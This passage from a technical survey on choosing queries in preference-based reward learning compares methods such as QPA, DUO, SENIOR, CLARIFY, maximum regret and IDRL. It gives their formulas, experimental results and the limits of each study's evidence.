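Hu and colleagues also give an error bound. The value of an action is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking it, with each reward counting less by a factor γ for every step of delay. If the reward model's average error on the behaviour of the current policy is at most ε, and estimating the values adds an error of at most α, the average error in the values is at most

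ε / (1 − γ) + α.

With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 can therefore grow into a value error of 1. Reward errors elsewhere do not enter the bound, but the bound covers only the value of the agent's current behavior. To improve, the agent has to compare its usual actions with ones it rarely takes, and reward errors on those rare actions can still make the comparison wrong.

QPA keeps the most recent trajectories, usually ten, and picks pairs from them at random. It has no score to maximise, so it needs only one reward model. The paper lists a query buffer of 100 trajectories for PEBBLE, so the change may amount to cutting the buffer to 10.

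QPA also makes two changes unrelated to selection. It draws half of the agent's training experience from the recent trajectories, and it cuts each answered pair into 20 pairs of shorter snippets, each labeled with the original answer.

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE, which chose pairs by disagreement, on six locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks. A simulated teacher gave between 60 and 10,000 error-free answers. The table shows averages over five runs, measured by return for locomotion and success rate for the arm.

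| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | QPA | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

QPA was ahead on every task, but only on Walker was the gap larger than PEBBLE's standard deviation.

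Two further experiments help separate the effect of the selection rule from that of QPA's other changes. In the first, Hu and colleagues changed only PEBBLE's selection rule, on two Walker tasks and Cheetah, and returns rose considerably. The gain could come from using recent trajectories or from dropping disagreement. In the second, they kept the rest of QPA but drew 20% or 50% of the queries from all the stored experience. Performance fell, which suggests that the gain came from recency. However, they tested fully uniform sampling only in the square. They also found that recent queries worked best together with the change to the agent's training data, so the selection rule accounts for only part of QPA's advantage.

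QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE on the Cheetah task when real people gave 100 answers. The two people who gave them were researchers on the study.

Misalignment can't explain every case where choosing queries by disagreement gives disappointing results. Hu and colleagues point out that misalignment does not arise in on-policy methods, which train only on fresh experience, and they count the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues as one of these. On some tasks, that method still did worse when it chose queries by disagreement than when it chose them at random.

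### Judging old trajectories by the current policy

An old trajectory may still show something that the agent would do today. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, therefore score each stored trajectory τ by how likely the current policy π would be to choose the same actions:

O(τ) = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the action taken in state sₜ. The learner then samples trajectories with probability proportional to

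max(0, (O(τ) − μ) / σ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of O over all stored trajectories. Suppose four trajectories have scores of −10, −20, −30 and −60. The mean is −30, so the learner samples the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, and never samples the other two.

The learner pairs random segments from the sampled trajectories and discards any pair for which all the reward models favour the same segment. It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability of answer A. With the usual three models, this is almost the same as ranking by variance. The two rankings can order two pairs differently only if the pairs' gaps differ by less than about 15%.

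Discarding the unanimous pairs matters more. In the earlier example with two reward models, DUO would discard the more informative pair, with predictions of 0.99 and 0.60, because both models favour A.

To avoid near-duplicate queries, DUO represents each query as a vector of the predicted differences in reward between its two segments at every time step. It clusters these vectors and shows the human the query closest to the centre of each cluster. Since the number of clusters depends on the data, DUO often uses fewer queries per session and spreads its query budget over more of the training.

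Feng and colleagues tested DUO on three locomotion tasks, with budgets of 200 or 1,000 answers, and four robot-arm tasks, with budgets of 400 to 10,000. They compared it with PEBBLE and four later methods, including QPA. DUO had the best final performance on most tasks, though QPA was slightly ahead on Cheetah. All the methods performed similarly at opening a door, but DUO needed only about 2,760 answers, while the others used nearly their whole budgets.

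DUO leaves the rest of PEBBLE unchanged, so its lead over PEBBLE is better evidence that query selection helps than QPA's lead is. But some of DUO's lead came from the timing of its questions. When Feng and colleagues spread the other methods' questions over a similar period on Quadruped, all of those methods improved, though DUO stayed ahead. A designer could change the timing this way with any selection rule.

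Removing any one of DUO's three parts lowered its performance. Selecting for uncertainty therefore seems to help even when the candidates already resemble the agent's current behaviour. QPA chooses among such candidates at random, so it does not use uncertainty. The baselines did not include uniform sampling from all the stored experience.

In a user study, one person familiar with the task answered 150 queries each for DUO and PEBBLE to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. The ten evaluations repeat the same learned behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how often training would succeed.

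*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests on language models whether uncertainty helps when the candidates come from the current policy. It studies an online form of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons of its own responses without a separate reward model. The learner selects comparisons first by the model's uncertainty and then by the predicted difference in reward. This method had trouble beating random selection with the same budget. The paper suggests that simple methods may be competitive when a model already has strong pre-training. The robots in DUO's tests had no such pre-training, so the two results need not conflict.

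### Why disagreement favours close pairs

Restricting queries to current behaviour can make them harder to answer. Hu and colleagues note that segments from a very small set of recent trajectories are more likely to resemble each other. Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement does little to avoid such similar pairs and may favour them.

*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) shows why. Suppose that each reward model estimates every segment's total reward with independent errors of the same typical size. Let p be the logistic probability that a person chooses the better segment, given the true difference in reward. If the errors are small, the variance of the models' predictions is roughly proportional to (p(1 − p))², which is largest for a tie. By the approximation in the section on ensembles, information gain is then proportional to p(1 − p), so it also favours close pairs, but less strongly.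 The table gives both quantities relative to their values for a tie.

| Difference in reward | p | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.07 |

The result depends on the errors being equally large for all segments. If the models are much less certain about one pair, that pair can have a high variance despite a large difference in reward.

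When Mu and colleagues had people compare videos of simulated robots, the answers matched the true reward less often as the difference in reward shrank. Close pairs would still make good queries if people judged them correctly. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, which is about language models, treats near-ties as the most informative queries because they are the most ambiguous.

S-EPOA therefore weighs a pair's uncertainty against how easy it is to judge. Its agent first practises a range of distinct skills without human input, and the learner estimates the total reward that each skill earns. For a pair of segments from two skills, the score is

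(1 + G)(1 + V),

where G is the difference between the skills' estimated rewards and V is the variance of the predicted answer, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with maximum variance but no difference in reward scores 2, while a pair with 0.5 on both scores 2.25.

Mu and colleagues used a simulated teacher that answered at random whenever the two full trajectories earned similar rewards. On most of seven robot tasks, S-EPOA did better than PEBBLE and two methods built on PEBBLE, all three of which select pairs by disagreement. But S-EPOA also changed the agent's early practice and trained the reward model on extra data labelled by that same model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the selection rule.

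### Choosing segments that move differently

For robot arms, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, measure distinguishability directly from the motion. They score a pair of segments A and B by

m = 1 / (Σ f_A(pₜ) + Σ f_B(pₜ)),

where pₜ is the position of the gripper at step t, and f_A and f_B estimate how densely the positions in each segment cluster around that point. A gripper that stays in one place has a high density and therefore a low score. With segments of 50 steps, a pair in which the grippers keep moving to new places can score up to 50 times higher than one in which they never move.

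The learner keeps the 30% of sampled pairs with the highest m. For each segment, it then uses principal component analysis to find the direction v along which the states vary most, and asks about the pairs with the lowest

d = v_A · v_B.

This second score is flawed because principal component analysis finds the line the robot moves along but not its direction of travel, so v and −v are equally valid results. A gripper approaching a door handle and one backing away from it along the same line can get a d of 1 or −1, depending on an arbitrary choice of sign. The rule may therefore reject an easy comparison or accept two nearly parallel motions.

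SENIOR's selection rule does not use the reward models, so it replaces disagreement. Ni and colleagues combined this rule with an exploration bonus for states that the agent has rarely visited but that resemble those in the preference data. They added both to PEBBLE and to MRN, which also adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates predict the answers. In this comparison, PEBBLE selected pairs by entropy and MRN by disagreement. The table shows average success over six robot-arm tasks, with 250 or 1,000 answers per task and five runs.

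| Base method | Without SENIOR | With SENIOR |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 53% | 86% |
| MRN | 54% | 97% |

QPA averaged 53% on the same tasks, no better than PEBBLE, so asking about recent behaviour does not help everywhere.

Ni and colleagues also tested the two additions separately. MRN improved with either one and did best with both. The selection rule contributed most on the door-locking task, and the exploration bonus did well on the handle-pressing task. The selection rule therefore beat disagreement with everything else unchanged, but Ni and colleagues did not compare it with uniform sampling.

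The improvement may have come from segments that were more informative because the robot was doing something in them. It cannot have come from questions being easier to answer, because the simulated teacher never made mistakes. In another test, making 10% of the answers wrong sharply reduced the success of both SENIOR's selection rule and QPA, but this does not show that SENIOR's questions prevent mistakes. No real people answered queries in this study, and the physical arm only ran policies already trained in simulation.

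### Learning which pairs people can compare

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) works with fixed recordings of behaviour and learns what makes a pair hard to compare from the questions that a person skips. A neural network turns each segment into 16 numbers, the coordinates of a point in space. Training moves two segments apart if the person could compare them and together if the person skipped the question. It also moves preferred segments closer to one another and rejected segments closer to one another.

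The learner divides the distances between segments into ranges. For each range, it estimates the share c of pairs that the person can compare. It then computes two numbers, max(0, 2c − 1) and c/(1 − c), rescales each to add up to 1 across the ranges, and averages them to get a weight:

| Distance | c | max(0, 2c − 1) | c/(1 − c) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.3 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
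| Large | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.71 |

If the three ranges are equally common among the candidates, sampling with these weights raises the share of comparable pairs from 57% to 73%. Of the pairs that pass this filter, the learner shows the human those with the highest disagreement.

The weights do not have to increase with distance. Nadagouda and colleagues expect people to struggle with entirely dissimilar options as well as nearly identical ones. CLARIFY could in principle learn to avoid both, whereas SENIOR's rule always favours a greater difference in direction.

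The main baseline was OPRL, the disagreement method from *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Both methods used the same recordings, kind of reward model and algorithm for training the agent, so the comparison isolates query selection unusually well. Each method got 1,000 queries on each of seven robot-arm tasks, 500 on Cheetah and 200 on Walker. A simulated teacher skipped any pair of segments whose rewards differed by less than a set fraction of the average segment's reward.

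With the fraction set at 50%, CLARIFY did better than OPRL on all nine tasks, and its average success on the robot arm was 58%, compared with 46% for OPRL. With the fraction at 70%, it did better on eight of the nine. Each result averages six runs.

The next table shows the percentage of queries that the teacher could answer at the 50% setting. MR is a standard reward-learning baseline, and Mu and colleagues describe no active selection for it.

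| Learner | Turning a dial | Hammering | Sweeping | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARIFY | 76 | 63 | 69 | 47 |
| OPRL | 32 | 13 | 26 | 16 |
| MR | 47 | 50 | 37 | 36 |

Disagreement therefore selected more pairs that were too close to judge, but OPRL still outperformed MR on all nine tasks. If MR chose its queries at random, the answers obtained using disagreement were valuable enough to make up for the many skipped questions. However, MR came from a different code base, so other differences may have contributed.

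CLARIFY also needed fewer queries. On the dial task, it reached 60% success with 100 queries, about the same as a baseline with 2,000. The paper labels this baseline MR, but its scores at 1,000 queries match OPRL's in the main results, so it is probably OPRL. The difference was smaller on the sweeping task, where CLARIFY reached 54% with 100 queries and the baseline reached 57% with 500.

Choosing only the pairs most likely to be comparable lowered success from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on sweeping, probably because the queries became too similar. Distinguishability therefore seems more useful as a filter on uncertain queries than as the only objective.

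The simulated teacher suits CLARIFY, because it skips pairs with similar rewards and the network learns to recognise exactly those pairs. Mu and colleagues therefore also answered queries themselves on the Walker task, with 100 answers in each of three runs per method:

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Queries they could answer | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
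| Return of the trained agent | 421 | 266 |

At these rates, 100 questions would give about 55 correct and 8 wrong answers with CLARIFY, and about 36 correct and 18 wrong with OPRL. Most of the difference comes from fewer mistakes, since the share of answerable questions rose by only ten percentage points. The labellers knew the tasks and followed written instructions to judge stability first, then speed, then posture. People with less guidance might make more mistakes with either method.

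## Selecting queries for better behaviour instead of better reward estimates

Asking about segments close to the current policy avoids only some of the questions that would not change what the agent does. Volume removal, information gain and ensemble disagreement all aim to reduce uncertainty about the reward, and some of that uncertainty does not affect which behaviour is best.

The speed-or-clearance example needs only one more trajectory to show this. Suppose that the car can also move into an empty lane, where it drives faster than in A and leaves more room than in B:

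| Trajectory | Features | Reward under w₁ (speed only) | Reward under w₂ (clearance only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| C, empty lane | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 |

Trajectory C is best under both reward vectors. Asking the person to compare A and B still has an expected information gain of 0.30 bits, but the car will take the empty lane whatever they answer.

This overlap seems to be common. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random weight vectors for the simulated driving task and computed the best path for each. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the paths clustered around a few values because many different weights led to nearly the same driving.

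### Expected value of information

Decision theory has a direct measure of what a question is worth, the expected value of information (EVOI). It is the improvement in reward that the learner expects from acting after the answer instead of before it. In the definition that *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) gives,

EVOI(q) = Σ P(a | q) U*(a) − U*,

where U* is the expected reward of the best available trajectory under the learner's current distribution, U*(a) is the same quantity after answer a, and the sum runs over the possible answers.

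Without the empty lane, the learner would currently choose A, which has an expected reward of 2. It would stay with A after answer A and switch to B after answer B. Averaged over the two answers, its expected reward rises to 2.25, so the question is worth 0.25. With the empty lane, the question is worth 0, although its information gain is the same.

EVOI takes a lot of computation because the learner must work out what it would do after every possible answer to every candidate question. With a pool of 500,000 pairs and two possible answers for each, it must solve a million planning problems before each query. At one second per problem, this would take almost 12 days, and in deep reinforcement learning each problem requires a training run.

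Even this calculation is greedy. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) point out in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that the exact value depends on every sequence of observations that could follow.

In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010), Viappiani and Boutilier showed that, under general assumptions, the best set of products to ask about is also the best set to recommend, which is the set from which the person's pick has the highest expected utility. For some problems, the learner can therefore search for this set directly, without planning for each possible answer. The 2012 rule by Akrour and colleagues is based on a similar quantity. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) builds such sets greedily, one option at a time, and cites a guarantee of at least 63% of the best possible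 value when people make no mistakes.

The shortcut is better suited to recommending products in a shop than to controlling a robot, because it relies on the query's options being things the learner could recommend. A robot's query often shows short segments, or a situation other than the one the robot will face, and a pool of random trajectories may contain none worth recommending.

### Maximum regret

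Wilde and colleagues restrict queries to paths that are each optimal for some plausible reward. They work with costs, so lower is better. Let P be the best path for the weights w_P, and Q the best path for w_Q. If the person's weights are really w_Q but the robot follows P, its regret is the ratio

r(P, w_Q) = c(P, w_Q) / c(Q, w_Q),

where c(P, w_Q) is the cost of P under w_Q. The learner asks about the pair that maximises

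p(w_P) p(w_Q) [r(P, w_Q) + r(Q, w_P)],

where p is the posterior probability. Both weight vectors therefore have to fit the answers so far, and each path has to be bad if the other vector is right.

Ratios stop making sense if rewards can be negative, so later papers replace them with differences in reward. For a linear reward, the sum of the two differences is

(w_P − w_Q) · (φ(P) − φ(Q)).

In the example without the empty lane, this is (1, −1) · (2, −1) = 3. Multiplying by the two probabilities of 0.5 gives a score of 0.75. With the empty lane, both weight vectors have the same best trajectory, so φ(P) − φ(Q) and the score are both zero. The rule by Katz and colleagues would still score this pair highly, because the weights are far apart.

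Large regret in both directions also tends to make a question easy, because a person with either set of weights would clearly prefer one option. This is not guaranteed when regret is measured as a ratio of costs. Costs of 0.1 and 0.2 have a ratio of 2, but under the logistic model a difference of 0.1 means the person chooses almost at random.

Wilde and colleagues compared this rule with information gain over ten queries, with 200 simulated users for each of three tasks. Driver had four features, and Extended Driver added others such as acceleration and distance travelled. In Mobile, a robot crossed a space with 18 areas that a user had marked as desirable or undesirable, which gave 19 weights to learn. They measured the weight error, a rescaled version of the alignment metric, and the path error, which is how much worse the robot's final path was for the user than the best path.

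On Driver, information gain had the lower weight error, but the two methods found about equally good paths. Maximum regret found better paths from the second to the eighth query, and information gain found slightly better ones at the end. The gap in path quality was wider with more features. On Extended Driver, three quarters of the maximum-regret runs had almost no path error after eight queries, while information gain improved little after the sixth and ended with a median error of about 0.05. On Mobile, maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs within five queries. Information gain still had a mean path error of about 0.15 after eight, although both methods estimated the weights equally poorly.

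The maximum-regret questions were also easier for the users, all of whom were simulated, on two of the tasks. The users' mean probability of answering correctly was 0.94 on Driver, compared with 0.84 for information gain, and 0.96 on Extended Driver, compared with 0.92. On Mobile it was 0.99 for both methods. The maximum-regret learner achieved this even though it assumed that every answer was correct with probability 0.85, however similar the paths, while the users followed the logistic model.

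In the two driving comparisons, information gain selected from 500,000 pairs of random paths, while maximum regret selected from pairs of 200 optimal paths. This difference could have biased the comparisons, but information gain's results did not change when it used the optimal paths. On Mobile, both methods used the same paths.

The main practical difficulty is that the learner needs a planner that can find the best path for any weights. The planner for the driving tasks sometimes returned poor paths, so the researchers kept a table of precomputed ones as a backup. Once the paths exist, scoring a pair takes little computation. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that maximum regret, unlike information gain, does not require summing over possible answers. However, the score ignores what an answer would reveal about candidate rewards other than the two used to generate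 the pair.

### Information about the difference in return

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) also uses information gain to choose queries, but the information is about which behaviour is best rather than about every reward. In its opening example, a robot collects food for a person and has time for only four steps. It can ask for a rating of any of four items. Two routes could be best, and both pass the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A learner trying to estimate every reward would ask about all four.

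Their method, IDRL, maintains a small set of candidate policies. To create one, it draws a reward function from the posterior and finds a policy that is good for that reward. Let G(π) be the expected return of policy π, the total reward it should collect, with later rewards counting slightly less. G(π) is uncertain because the reward is. IDRL first picks the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain:

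(π₁, π₂) = argmax H(G(π) − G(π′)).

It then asks the query that should reveal most about this difference:

q* = argmax I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q).

If both policies collect a reward equally often, it cancels out of the difference in their returns. Suppose one route collects the apple and the other the corn, and each item's reward has a variance of 1, independent of the rest. The difference in return then has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple lowers this to 1, while an exact rating of the cherry leaves it at 2. Plain information gain about the reward would be the same for both ratings.

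Lindner and colleagues considered asking for information about which policy is optimal, but this would require a distribution over all possible policies. This approach would also use questions to distinguish policies that are almost equally good.

On Driver, IDRL found better policies with fewer queries than its competitors, which included a version of maximum regret. Its lead over ordinary information gain was small, in line with what Wilde and colleagues had found on that task. IDRL did much better in a corridor where a simulated robot had to walk to a goal and stop. The queries asked for ratings of short clips from the whole corridor instead of comparisons. The table shows the regret after 20 queries, averaged over 30 runs (lower is better).

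| Method | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Information gain did slightly worse than random queries, because it spread its questions over parts of the corridor that did not help improve the policy. IDRL first asked about the area near the robot's starting position, then about other parts of the corridor as the policy improved. Its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

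IDRL took about 40 hours of computing time with frequent updates, while the other methods took two or three. Updating the candidates only once cut this to 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but lost much of IDRL's advantage, as the last row of the table shows.

A neural-network version learned eight standard simulated-robot tasks from 1,400 comparisons each. On average, it learned faster than information gain and random selection. It was clearly better on Hopper, about equal on Walker and worse than random selection on HalfCheetah, but these individual results are uncertain because each task had only five runs. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variation came from which segments were available as queries, a factor separate from the scoring rule. This version took about four times as long as the other methods.

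### Settling the reward up to equivalent behaviour

Both methods need good policies for many possible rewards. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid this by letting the designer define when two rewards count as similar. A function f(w, w′) is high if w and w′ lead to similar behaviour, whether or not the weights themselves are close. The learner chooses the query that maximises

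Σ E[P(a | w) P(a | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(a | w)],

where the sum runs over the answers a, and w and w′ are independent draws from the current distribution. This equals the expected similarity of two draws from the posterior after the answer. The learner can compute it from one set of samples, without drawing new ones for every candidate query.

Suppose f is 0 if two rewards are equivalent and −1 otherwise. If equivalence means ranking all trajectories the same way, w₁ and w₂ in the speed-or-clearance example are not equivalent. Two random draws then differ with probability 0.5 before the question about A and B and an expected 0.31 after it, so the question is useful. If equivalence means having the same best trajectory, and the empty lane is available, f is 0 for every pair of draws and no question can improve it.

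The method takes more computation per query than information gain. With 1,000 sampled weights, using every pair of samples takes about a million multiplications per candidate answer instead of about a thousand. But the method doesn't need a planner unless computing f requires one.

Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f:

- Log-likelihood asks whether one reward gives a high probability to the choices that the other would make on a reference set of queries.
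- The ρ-projection turns each reward into a softmax distribution over reference trajectories and measures the distance between the distributions.
- EPIC is an existing distance between reward functions that disregards certain changes which leave the optimal policy the same.

Information gain is a special case in which f is the logarithm of the posterior density. With this f, a weight that affects a few trajectories matters as much as one that affects nearly all of them.

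In each experiment, the learner asked its questions in one domain, and Ellis and colleagues measured how well the learned reward carried over to another. In the first task, the learner asked about a Sawyer robot arm feeding a patient, to learn a reward for a different arm, the Jaco. In the second, it asked about comments in a Reddit forum on veterinary questions, to learn a measure of writing quality for a philosophy forum. The third task was artificial, with 15 features, ten of which were distributed differently in the new domain. The new objectives beat information gain on all three tasks and every measure tested. Each objective usually scored best on its own measure, but on the Reddit task the log-likelihood version eventually scored best on the ρ-projection measure too.

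An objective is expected to do well on the measure it optimises, so the new objectives' wins on the other measures are stronger evidence. Still, they had an advantage because their reference sets came from the domain where the reward would be used, while information gain did not use any information about that domain. Every task, including the Reddit one, used simulated teachers, and the measures compared reward functions without training a policy on them.

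### When the reward is needed elsewhere

The best argument for information gain is that a system may need its reward in a situation it has not met yet. When the road has an empty lane, the question about A and B has no value. Once traffic fills that lane, the car has to choose between A and B, and the answer is worth 0.25. A learner that skipped the question then has to ask the person or guess. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL might not be best for learning a reward that generalises to other environments.

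How much this matters depends on how different the new situations are. Wilde and colleagues generated 200 estimates of the weights of each of 40 simulated users, and created five new driving scenarios by moving the other car. Path error in the original scenario correlated with path error in the new ones at 0.92, while weight error correlated with it at only 0.28. Good behaviour in one scenario was therefore a better sign of good behaviour in similar ones than approximately correct weights were. But when the alignment metric was above 0.98, the estimated weights gave the best path in every scenario, so weights do transfer if the learner can estimate them that accurately.

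On Mobile, neither error predicted performance when the start and goal positions were new. Each weight belonged to one area of the map, so learning which areas to avoid on one route taught the robot little about the areas on another. A learner that asks only about the current route will leave the weights for other areas unknown. Information gain would assign value to queries about them if its pool included paths through those areas.

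Information gain transferred worst in the experiments by Ellis and colleagues, which limits the reply. If a designer can supply examples from the settings where the reward will be used, aiming the questions at them works better than trying to learn every weight. The case for information gain is strongest when nobody can supply such examples, or when planning for many candidate rewards would take too long.
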